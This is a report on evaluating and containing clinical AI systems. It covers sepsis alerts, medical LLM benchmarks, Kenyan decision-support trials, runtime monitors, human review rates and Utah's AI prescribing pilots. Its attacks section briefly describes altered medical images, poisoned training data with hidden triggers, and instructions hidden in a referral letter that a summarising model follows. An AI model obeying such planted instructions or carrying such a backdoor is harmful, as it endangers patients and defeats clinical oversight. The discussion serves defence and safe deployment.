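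Letting the program abstain also conflicts with the reliability requirement for the sepsis alert, which counts as missed any patient the program can't score. That rule is right when the program abstains without telling anyone. But if the nurse gets a message that there is no score and examines the patient, it would be fairer to report these cases separately. Counting them as missed would give the vendor a reason to make the program guess.

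### Deliberate attacks

Disturbances arise by chance in ordinary stress tests, but an attacker chooses them. A program that fails on one in 10,000 randomly disturbed images may fail every time for someone who has found the right disturbance, so the statistics used to bound rare failures don't apply to attacks.

One kind of attack alters the input, for example by changing an image so slightly that a radiologist sees no difference but a model gives a different diagnosis. In 2019, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Science* that people who profit from insurance claims have an incentive to alter the images that support those claims.

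Another kind of attack corrupts the training data. The resulting model may behave normally except when a particular pattern appears in its input, and an ordinary test set will probably miss such a fault. Controlling who can change the data and recording where it came from offer better protection than ordinary testing.

A third kind of attack targets language models. Someone hides an instruction in a document, such as a referral letter, and a model that is meant only to summarise the letter follows the instruction. The damage depends heavily on what else the model has permission to do.

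Frameworks are vaguer about attacks than about accidents. The *FUTURE-AI* experts disagreed on whether to recommend systematic tests against altered inputs, and resolved this by moving the topic from robustness to data security. There, the guideline recommends that developers and hospitals regularly evaluate their protections. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US measurement agency, also treats altered inputs and poisoned data as security concerns. It doesn't list hidden instructions, but a separate 2025 NIST report on attacks covers them.

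ISO's draft comes closest to specifying a test. It counts resistance to altered inputs as part of robustness and measures that resistance by the share of cases a model gets wrong when an attacker can change each input by up to a fixed amount. But the developer chooses which robustness properties to assess, and the measure covers only slight changes to an input, not an instruction inserted in a letter.

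None of the three documents is binding. The EU's AI Act will be binding for the systems it covers. It requires makers of high-risk systems to take measures against poisoned data and altered inputs "where appropriate", but it doesn't prescribe a particular test. A hospital that wants evidence of how well a system withstands attacks will have to write the tests into its contract.

### Three definitions and no pass mark

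The three documents define robustness in similar words but draw its borders differently.

| Document | A system is robust if it keeps its performance… | Relation to reliability | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FUTURE-AI* | "under expected or unexpected variations in the input data" | Robustness includes reliability, safety and security | Left to the development team |
| NIST's framework | "under a variety of circumstances" | Robustness comes under "valid and reliable" | Left to human judgement |
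| ISO's draft | "under any circumstances" | Robustness is part of reliability | The developer, before testing |

The second and third columns matter to a buyer. A vendor that promises "robustness" under *FUTURE-AI* is also promising something about security, but under NIST's framework security is a separate promise. NIST also expects a robust system to limit harm in unexpected settings, so a sepsis program that shuts down and warns the nurse meets that expectation better than one that keeps producing bad scores. Under ISO's draft, a system can also be robust by handing control to a person, in which case the tester has to check how well it detects when to do so.

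No system keeps its performance "under any circumstances", so ISO's draft narrows the phrase to make it usable. The developer describes the intended conditions and the disturbances, decides before the test how large a drop in performance is acceptable, and justifies that figure in writing. The system passes if the measured drop is smaller. This is the easiest of the three approaches to check, but it isn't yet a standard. The draft was at the close-of-voting stage in April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, the listing by Serbia's standards institute (ISS).

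As with the risk criteria under ISO 14971, leaving the figure to the developer is reasonable, but a buyer has to ask what it was. For the sepsis alert, a hospital might write its own:

"When the latest lactate result is missing, sensitivity falls by no more than five percentage points. When a result is outside the range agreed with the laboratory, the program gives no score and alerts the nurse within five minutes. It withholds scores for at most 10% of patients overall and 15% in any age group."

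Another hospital could defend different numbers, as long as it too fixes them before the tests.

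## Testing language models for clinical use

A missing lactate result either changes a sepsis alert or it doesn't, so a tester can count the changes. If the vendor adds a language model that reads each flagged patient's chart and writes the doctor half a page of advice, the tester can't calculate sensitivity or specificity for that advice until someone has decided what good advice contains.

### Why advice is harder to score than an alert

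A clinical question may have several right answers. Two good doctors might choose different antibiotics for the same patient, and a tester who accepts only one choice would mark the other as an error. Accurate advice can also do harm if it leaves out an important step. If a model's answer recommends antibiotics without mentioning that blood cultures should be taken first, a hurried doctor may skip them and lose the best chance of identifying the microbe responsible.

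The advice may also change with the wording of the chart, for example when one nurse writes "drowsy" and another writes "sleepy". Even the same chart can produce different advice, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose 5% of replies to a question contain a dangerous error, independently of each other. A tester who asks once will probably not see the error. If ten doctors each ask once, the chance that at least one gets a dangerous reply is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

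### Exam questions

The simplest tests avoid these problems by using multiple-choice questions. MedQA, for example, takes its questions from medical licensing exams. The examiners set the right answer in advance and a computer checks the model's choice against it, so graders can't disagree. Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA in 2023, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). Models have since saturated such tests (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, *First, do NOHARM*, 2025), so the scores hardly separate one good model from another.

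A model may have seen the exam questions during training. *LiveMedBench* (2026) is designed to prevent this, and it grades written answers instead of multiple-choice letters. A model may also pick up clues from the wording. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models scored highly on questions about medical images without seeing the images. Exams also supply the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, which a doctor on a ward doesn't have.

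### Rubrics written by physicians

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test written replies. It worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 health conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The doctors also wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, each with a positive or negative number of points. The score for a reply is

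score = points for all the criteria it meets ÷ total of the positive points available

A rubric for the sepsis advice might give 10 points for starting antibiotics promptly, 7 for taking cultures first and 5 for checking allergies, and subtract 9 for telling the doctor to wait for more results. A reply that covers everything except cultures scores 15 ÷ 22, or 68%. One that covers everything except allergies scores 77%, although it is more dangerous for an allergic patient.

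GPT-4.1, a language model, grades the replies. OpenAI compared its grades with physicians' using macro F1, which averages how well two graders match on the criteria a reply met and on those it didn't. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 out of a possible 1, about as close to the physicians as they were to each other, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). The physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the items they both judged, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.51.

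HealthBench scores depend on which model grades the replies. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma-4-31B, which agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.698 against 0.672) but was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation. A hospital should therefore compare two products' scores only if the same model graded both. It should also ask about each product's worst replies, not just the average. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that scores fell by a third when researchers looked at worst-case performance.

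OpenAI's newer test, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' own questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 outscored human doctors on it, even when the doctors had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI designed the test and sells GPT-5.4, which is also the recommended grader, according to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). A grader may favour answers that resemble its own. As a sensible safeguard, *JHealthBench-L* also reports a model's rank under a second grader when the first grader and the tested model come from the same developer.

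Another weakness of rubrics is that they score only what their writers anticipated. If the sepsis advice includes an invented test result and no criterion mentions that test, the reply loses no points. *When Rubrics Fail* planted errors in models' answers and found blind spots in the grading. Some company benchmarks now deduct points for any unsupported addition. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), these deductions account for most of the difference between the leading models in two of these benchmarks.

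### Counting potential harm

The NOHARM benchmark scores each error by the damage it could do. Wu and colleagues built 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from 4,356 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Eight language models suggested good and bad things a doctor might do in each case, and physicians condensed the suggestions into 4,249 actions.

Three physicians then rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings. They gave a 9 if leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 if taking it could cause severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three raters agreed it was. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24.

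Suppose the right care for a patient consists of one action with weight 24, two with weight 8 and four with weight 1, for a total weight of 44. A reply that omits only the most important action covers six of the seven actions but scores 20 ÷ 44, or 45%, for completeness, while one that omits all four minor actions covers three and scores 40 ÷ 44, or 91%. The main score combines completeness with a similar measure of how much of the advice is appropriate.

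Google's Gemini models match each reply to the list of actions. Their judgments agreed with physicians' at a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.78 between physicians. This agreement is much higher than the Japanese physicians reached, probably because judging whether a reply recommends a particular blood test is easier than judging whether it explains something well.

In tests in mid-2026, 20 notable models and four specialised clinical tools gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. AMBOSS, which makes one of the clinical tools, reports that its product had the highest main score, 86.15%.

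Wu and colleagues also changed details of the cases in ways that specialists agreed should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the changed versions. For comparison, the researchers scored the option of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. So even the worst model was better than no advice, which matters where patients wait months for a specialist.

These percentages don't show how often patients would be injured, since a doctor might reject bad advice or take an obvious step that the model left out. The grader also often counts an action as missing if the reply only implies it. For the sepsis vendor, the main limitation is that the cases came from outpatient clinics and were mostly not urgent, so a good result is weak evidence of how the model would perform with a patient deteriorating on a ward.

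### Simulated patients and chatbots for the public

A written case gives a model every relevant fact, but real patients mention only a few until they are asked. To test how well a model asks questions, Tao Tu and colleagues at Google had actors play patients in typed conversations with either AMIE, an experimental diagnostic model, or a primary care doctor. In results published in *Nature* in 2025, specialists rated AMIE higher on most measures, although the doctors may have been at a disadvantage because they rarely consult by typing. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports a later test of this kind in a primary care clinic.

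Members of the public are less helpful to a language model than actors playing patients. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where they should go for help. When given the scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who didn't use them. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't act on a correct suggestion. The researchers also had language models play the patients, but these simulations didn't predict how real people would fare. The models tested are now old, but even a new one can't consider a symptom unless the patient mentions it or the model asks about it.

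OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for the public in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, producing 960 replies. Three physicians had independently decided how urgent each case was (AAFP, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*). The chatbot did well on moderately urgent cases, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in about 65% of nonurgent cases.

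ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, according to Medical Brief's *ChatGPT Health fails to ID emergencies*. In one case, however, it described the danger signs of early respiratory failure and still advised the patient to wait, DHInsights reported. A tester who graded only the explanation would have passed that reply. The chatbot's suicide alerts sometimes appeared for people at lower risk but not for people at higher risk, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026).

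OpenAI responded that it welcomes independent research, according to The Gentle Light's *ChatGPT Health misses many medical emergencies, study finds*. The 16 versions of each case are not independent, so the 52% is less precise than an estimate from 960 independent replies would be. In longer conversations with real users, the chatbot might ask about the missing symptom, but these cases were clearly written and complete, and the Oxford study gives little reason to expect that worried people would describe their symptoms better.

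### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and an internship. Its program, AI Consult, reads the record as the officer fills it in and sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name. The program then shows a green light for no concerns, a yellow light with optional advice, or a red light with a warning the officer must read before continuing, but the officer makes every decision.

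*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the program as Penda introduced it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a formal trial of an almost identical tool. Both studies randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
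|---|---|---|
| Period | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians, 15 clinics | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians, 16 clinics |
| Judges of care | 108 physicians chosen by OpenAI, who rated 5,666 visits | Six Kenyan family physicians, who rated 2,000 visits |
| Quality of care | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate plan both about 1.7 times as high |
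| Patients' health | 3.8% not feeling better with the program, 4.3% without (not significant) | Treatment failed for 2.2% with the program, 2.0% without (not significant) |
| Median visit | 16.4 minutes with the program, 13.0 without | 11 minutes in both groups |
| Funder | OpenAI, which also took part in the analysis | Gates Foundation |

The physicians who rated visits in the first study didn't know which clinicians had used the program. When two of them rated the same visit, they agreed poorly on whether it contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference, so it doesn't account for the result. Coaching is a bigger problem. In the first month, the program made no clear difference to treatment errors. Penda then coached the clinicians who had it and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues,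 and the gap widened. The 13% difference in treatment errors therefore reflects both the program and the coaching.

Both studies judged care mainly from the clinicians' notes, and the program encouraged fuller notes. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits in the first study, it found 21.5% fewer treatment errors, rather than 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest the gap may exist because a language model had also checked the notes as the clinicians wrote them.

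In the trial, treatment "failed" if, within 14 days, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The trial was designed to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the program. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably reversed because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the program's group and 24 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. A result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of benefit, although the trial does make a large effect unlikely.

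The trial may also have missed some benefits. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the program had helped her catch an infant's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A child sent home with an undetected defect might seem well for the next 14 days and count as a success. Patients' reports can also be misleading. In the first study, those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

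The University of Birmingham's press notice, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, describes the program as safe. Reviewers found that it caused none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, six of which were deaths. By the 3/n rule, however, finding no events caused by the program among 4,693 patients is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,560. At that rate, the program could cause about 250 serious events a year across Penda's roughly 400,000 annual visits. Agweyu and colleagues are more careful than the press notice and warn that their trial was too small to detect rare harms.

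Both studies took place in one private urban network with an unusually strong programme for improving care. Two of the trial's researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4o. They may give better advice, but their effect on patients cannot be inferred from this trial.

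### Why a high score doesn't make a ward safe

A benchmark tests whether a model's advice is right, but a patient benefits only if the advice also arrives in time and someone acts on it. Suppose a sepsis model gives the right advice for 95% of patients who need a change in treatment, the advice reaches the doctor in time for 90% of those, and the doctor acts on it for 60% of the patients whose advice arrives in time. Then 51% of the patients who need a change benefit. Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would increase this to 53%, while persuading doctors to act on 80% of the advice would increase it to 68%.

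Penda ran into both problems. In early tests, the program checked the record only when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the officer had usually explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. Later, the program responded slowly when many clinicians used it at once, and Penda had to rewrite the code. One infant died after the program produced several red warnings that the clinician may never have seen.

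Clinicians also ignore good advice. The trial's physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe to some degree. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in only a fifth of cases and not at all in almost a quarter. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 doctors in the United States wrote better plans when they could consult GPT-5.4, but they also left out many of its good suggestions and still scored below many of the models working alone. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's own answers.

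The benchmark doesn't justify removing the doctor, because it scores only the actions on its list, for a written case that somebody has already prepared. It can't show what happens when the chart is wrong, which a doctor at the bedside may notice. A supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that most studies comparing AI with physicians use simulated cases and don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

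The best way to address these doubts is to compare patients treated with and without the finished product where staff will use it. This is slow and expensive. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Benchmarks are still useful because a hospital can run one overnight on every new version and reject any that has become worse. For the sepsis advice, a reasonable sequence would be a benchmark built from the hospital's own cases, then a silent trial in which physicians grade the pages, then a comparison between wards.

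### What to test when the model can act

The next version might be an agent that can search the record, order a lactate test, draft a prescription and page a doctor. If its final message reads "Lactate ordered, doctor informed", the tester has to check the record system and the pager log to find out whether both things happened.

The safest place to test a language model for clinical use is a copy of the hospital's systems filled with invented patients. MedAgentBench, which Stanford researchers published in 2025, tests agents on 300 tasks in a simulated record system. For each task, a tester can check whether the agent opened the right patient's chart, placed the order only once, and left everything else unchanged. The tester should also simulate failures, such as the laboratory system not responding, to check that the agent tells a nurse instead of ordering the test repeatedly or making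 up the result.

Small error rates add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, completes a 20-step task without error only 82% of the time. It might notice and correct some mistakes, but it can't take back a drug that a nurse has already given, so the tester should count irreversible errors separately.

Tests of agents that only produce text are easier to grade but have the same weaknesses as other rubric-based tests. *EvidenceAgentBench*, which scores agents on summarising clinical evidence, uses language models as judges. A comparison of their verdicts with physicians' on 52 answers is planned but not yet done. The paper also quotes the FDA's 2026 discussion paper, which proposes testing the device as deployed, "and not the foundation model standing alone". For an agent, the device includes its tools, permissions and the record system, so a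 change to any of them is a reason to repeat the tests.

A hospital might require an agent to complete 500 runs on invented patients with no orders for the wrong person. Even if the agent passed, the true rate could still be as high as one wrong order in about 170 runs, by the 3/n rule for 95% confidence. Few hospitals would accept that rate for antibiotics, so they also have to limit which orders the agent can place.

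## Containment through limits on action, human review and fallback

An agent that places one wrong order in 170 is less dangerous if containment limits the harm a wrong order can do. Before deploying the version of the sepsis program that orders antibiotics itself, the hospital can restrict what the program may order, cap the doses, require a doctor's signature, arrange who takes over when the program abstains, make it easy to switch off, and plan a staged release.

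### From permissions to the off switch

Narrow permissions come first because they work without anyone watching. The program needs to read vital signs and laboratory results on the general wards and order perhaps four antibiotics. It doesn't need to order morphine or cancel a doctor's orders, so its account in the record system shouldn't allow either. Telling a language model never to order morphine is a much weaker safeguard, because the model may misapply the instruction or follow a contrary one hidden in a referral letter. The hospital should also test the limits by trying forbidden orders from the program's account. In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their test environments were not sealed as intended.

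A permitted drug can still do harm at the wrong dose, so hospitals add hard limits. Suppose an antibiotic's dose is 5 mg per kilogram, so a 70 kg patient should get 350 mg. If someone enters the weight in pounds, the program reads 154 kg and orders 770 mg. A limit of 5 mg per kilogram won't stop the order, because it uses the same wrong weight, but a flat cap of 500 mg will. The cap would still miss the same mistake for a 40 kg patient, whose weight would be entered as 88 and who would get 440 mg instead of 200 mg. The hospital would also need a check that compares each new weight with the last one.

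Hard limits work better than warnings, which clinicians mostly dismiss. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. But hard limits can also harm patients. Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial in *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010 that tested a near-absolute block on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Clinicians who met the block dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13.5% under usual practice. The researchers ended the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. A hospital should therefore reserve hard limits for actions that almost no patient needs, and give doctors a quick way to override them for the exceptions.

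Human confirmation means that nobody gives the drug until a doctor has signed the order. It stops only the errors that the doctor notices.

When the program abstains, it has to hand the patient over to a particular person, because a message sent to a shared inbox at three in the morning may go unread, leaving nobody to take over. The program should page a named doctor with the latest readings and the reason it stopped, and page the next doctor if the first doesn't answer within, say, ten minutes.

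The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, covers switching off AI systems in *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*. Under this principle, people must be able to ensure that systems that risk undue harm or behave in undesired ways can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". A doctor overrides the program by cancelling one order, a vendor repairs it by correcting its handling of weights, and a hospital decommissions it by ceasing to use it.

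Switching a system off "safely" is the hardest part of the principle to satisfy. If the hospital has cut its nurses' rounds, switching off the sepsis program leaves patients with less protection than they had before it was introduced. The principle applies only "as appropriate" and includes no test, so a hospital has to write its own. For example, the test could require that the nurse in charge can stop all automatic orders within one minute, that unsigned orders go to a named doctor, and that full rounds resume within the hour. Staff should rehearse this, including at night.

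Staged release limits the number of patients affected by a fault that testing missed. The program might first suggest orders, then place them for a doctor to sign, then order one antibiotic on one ward without a doctor's signature. The hospital should decide in advance which results would move the program to the next stage and which would return it to an earlier one.

### A simple monitor beside a complex program

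Aviation engineers use a design called runtime assurance, which combines a limit on action with a fallback. It suits software too complex to prove correct. Lui Sha described an influential version in 2001, and the standards body ASTM International published a practice for aircraft in 2017.

1. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, flies the aircraft.
2. A monitor, simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, repeatedly checks how close the aircraft is to a safety boundary.
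3. When the boundary is near, the monitor hands control to a backup, which is also simple and verified and may do nothing except level the wings and climb.
4. Once the aircraft is well clear, the complex controller may take over again.

The boundary has to leave the backup enough room:

takeover height = rate of descent × switching delay + height lost in the recovery + margin

An aircraft descending at 100 metres per second loses 100 metres if switching to the backup takes one second. If recovery takes another 300 metres, the switch must begin at an altitude of at least 400 metres, plus a margin for errors in the map and the altimeter. If it began at 350 metres, the aircraft would hit the ground even if the backup worked correctly. American F-16 fighters have carried a system of this kind since 2014, with the human pilot as the complex controller. If the pilot passes out in a dive, the system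 pulls the aircraft up. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

The monitor for an AI that prescribes drugs could be a short list of rules. The drug must be on the permitted list, the dose must be within the limits for the patient's weight and kidney function, the record must show no allergy to the drug, and no one may have ordered the same drug in the past eight hours. A pharmacist can write and test each rule without knowing how the AI works.

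Finding a backup is harder because no single action is safe for every patient, whereas climbing is nearly always safe for an aircraft. Refusing a doubtful antibiotic order protects someone with an allergy but may kill someone in septic shock. The best backup is probably to hold the order and page a doctor, with nurses following the hospital's written sepsis protocol if the doctor doesn't come. The boundary has to allow time for this. If a patient needs the drug within an hour, and the doctor may take 20 minutes to respond and the pharmacy 25 minutes to deliver it, the AI and its monitor have to decide within the first 15 minutes.

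A monitor can check height directly with an altimeter, but it has no direct way to check whether a patient has an infection. The sepsis program's 576 false alarms a year could all lead to orders that pass the monitor, because the drug and dose would be right for a patient with sepsis. Runtime assurance can contain wrong doses, duplicate orders and orders for drugs the patient is known to be allergic to, but the person who signs the order has to catch a wrong diagnosis.

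### How many errors a reviewer catches

Suppose the AI errs in 5% of cases and doctors review every case. If they catch 60% of the errors, 2% of cases are still wrong after review. If they become less vigilant and catch only 20%, that figure rises to 4%.

Doctors also sometimes overrule an AI that was right, which the simple sum leaves out:

share wrong after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. If f is 1%, the share of outputs that are wrong after review is 2.95% with vigilant doctors and 4.95% with tired ones. In the second case, the hospital pays doctors to read every order, but their review barely reduces the error rate.

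Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of an AI's errors as the AI improves, because people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A better AI is still worth having. If it makes errors in 1% of cases and reviewers catch only a fifth of them, errors remain in only 0.8% of cases. But a catch rate measured on a poor early version will probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in a later one.

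Reviewers also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when it is wrong. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled earlier studies of clinical decision support and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. More recent experiments have deliberately introduced errors.

In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with help from a pretend AI, which suggested the wrong category for 12 of 40 mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose correctly 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but still only 45.5% when it was wrong.

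Training in AI may not prevent this either. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73%, and those whose advice had none scored 85%.

Both results overstate the harm of bad advice, because they compare it with good advice instead of no advice. A 2023 study in *JAMA* by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by first measuring how accurately 457 American clinicians diagnosed the cause of breathing failure on their own. They were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI raised their accuracy by about three percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased AI didn't significantly reduce the harm, which weakens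 the case for frameworks that rely on explanations to keep reviewers alert.

These were all written or simulated cases, and a doctor may take more care when a real patient could die. A doctor on a ward is also busier and more often interrupted, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. Clinicians don't always follow machines, either. The clinical officers in Kenya ignored many correct warnings. A hospital can't assume its clinicians will catch the same share of AI errors as those in published studies, so it has to measure its own rate.

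Airport scanners occasionally add the image of a fake weapon to a real bag and record whether the screener notices. A hospital could test doctors in the same way by planting wrong orders among those awaiting signature, provided the system withdraws any signed ones before they reach the pharmacy. If doctors catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so the hospital should plant closer to 100 for a more precise estimate. It should also limit workload, since a doctor who signs 100 orders an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each.

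### Whether staff can still take over

Fallback works only if people can do the work without the machine, and they may lose that skill if they stop using it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared the unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

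The study wasn't randomised, and other things changed between the two periods. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so doctors may have been more hurried. Deskilling also doesn't easily explain why doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it was introduced. Such tools usually raise detection in randomised trials, so the doctors would have to have lost more skill in three months than the AI could make up for. Fewer adenomas among the later patients probably explain at least part of the fall. The result is a good reason to keep measuring unaided performance, but it doesn't establish how fast skill decays.

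People who rely on automation may lose some skills sooner than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (*Human Factors*, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, but had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If nurses are similar, those who rely on a sepsis alert will still know how to take a blood pressure but may be slower to suspect sepsis. Drills with the alert switched off would give them practice, and a hospital could also record how many cases they spot unprompted.

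### What Utah lets a program renew

Utah is testing nearly all these safeguards at once. In January 2026 Doctronic, a telehealth company, began using an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions there. A state law allows officials to waive rules for selected AI companies, including the rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms, which the parties signed in October 2025.

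The program may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a treatment. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the program looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If the answers conflict or the case is complicated, it passes the patient to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI.

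The agreement limits the program to a list of about 190 drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The list attached to the agreement still includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally check with regular blood tests. It also includes ketorolac, a painkiller whose American label limits treatment to five days, although the shortest renewal is 30 days. The program's clinical rules should refuse that renewal, but a hard limit on duration would block it without relying on them.

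In the May memorandum, the Office proposed tighter limits for some drugs:

- removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, along with similar drugs;
- asking about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent clots, with a physician's visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results after that;
- barring automatic renewal of short, tapering courses of steroids;
- requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug.

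State officials later reported that one drug had come off the list.

The memorandum also discusses information the program lacks. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but not that their kidneys are failing or their blood pressure is now too low. The Office considered requiring access to the patient's medical record but decided only to encourage it, with a free telehealth appointment as the alternative. It gave three reasons: the list already excludes the drugs for which the record matters most, pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions with similarly limited information, and the pilot will produce useful data. It also noted that a strict requirement could shut out patients without a primary care provider, about 22% of adults in Utah. The comparison with pharmacists and telehealth doctors is fair up to a point, but the Office concedes that missing information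 matters most in chronic disease, which these drugs treat.

### How the physicians step back

Human review decreases in three stages. In September 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, started a Utah pilot with the same structure, described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It issues first prescriptions as well as renewals, but selects only from topical acne treatments approved in advance.

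| Physician review | Doctronic: renewals of about 190 drugs | Nolla: acne treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | All, for the first 250 patients | All, for the first 100 patients |
| Afterwards | All, for the next 1,000 patients | Daily, for 500 patients |
| Afterwards, on a sample | 5–10% each month | Weekly |

Having physicians review every case at first and then gradually fewer is sensible, and so is a shorter first stage for acne creams than for blood thinners. But the number of patients reviewed is small. If physicians found no dangerous recommendations among Doctronic's first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the 3/n rule. If they found none among 1,250, it could still be as high as 0.24%. The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure before moving to the next stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets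 no required levels.

In the third stage, reviewers would not see most of the dangerous renewals. Suppose the program issues 10,000 renewals a month and one in a thousand is dangerous. A 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss them about 35% of the time. By the time a reviewer finds one, the patient may have been taking the drug for weeks. Reviewers would use the same hours better by checking every renewal of the riskiest drugs and fewer renewals of vitamins.

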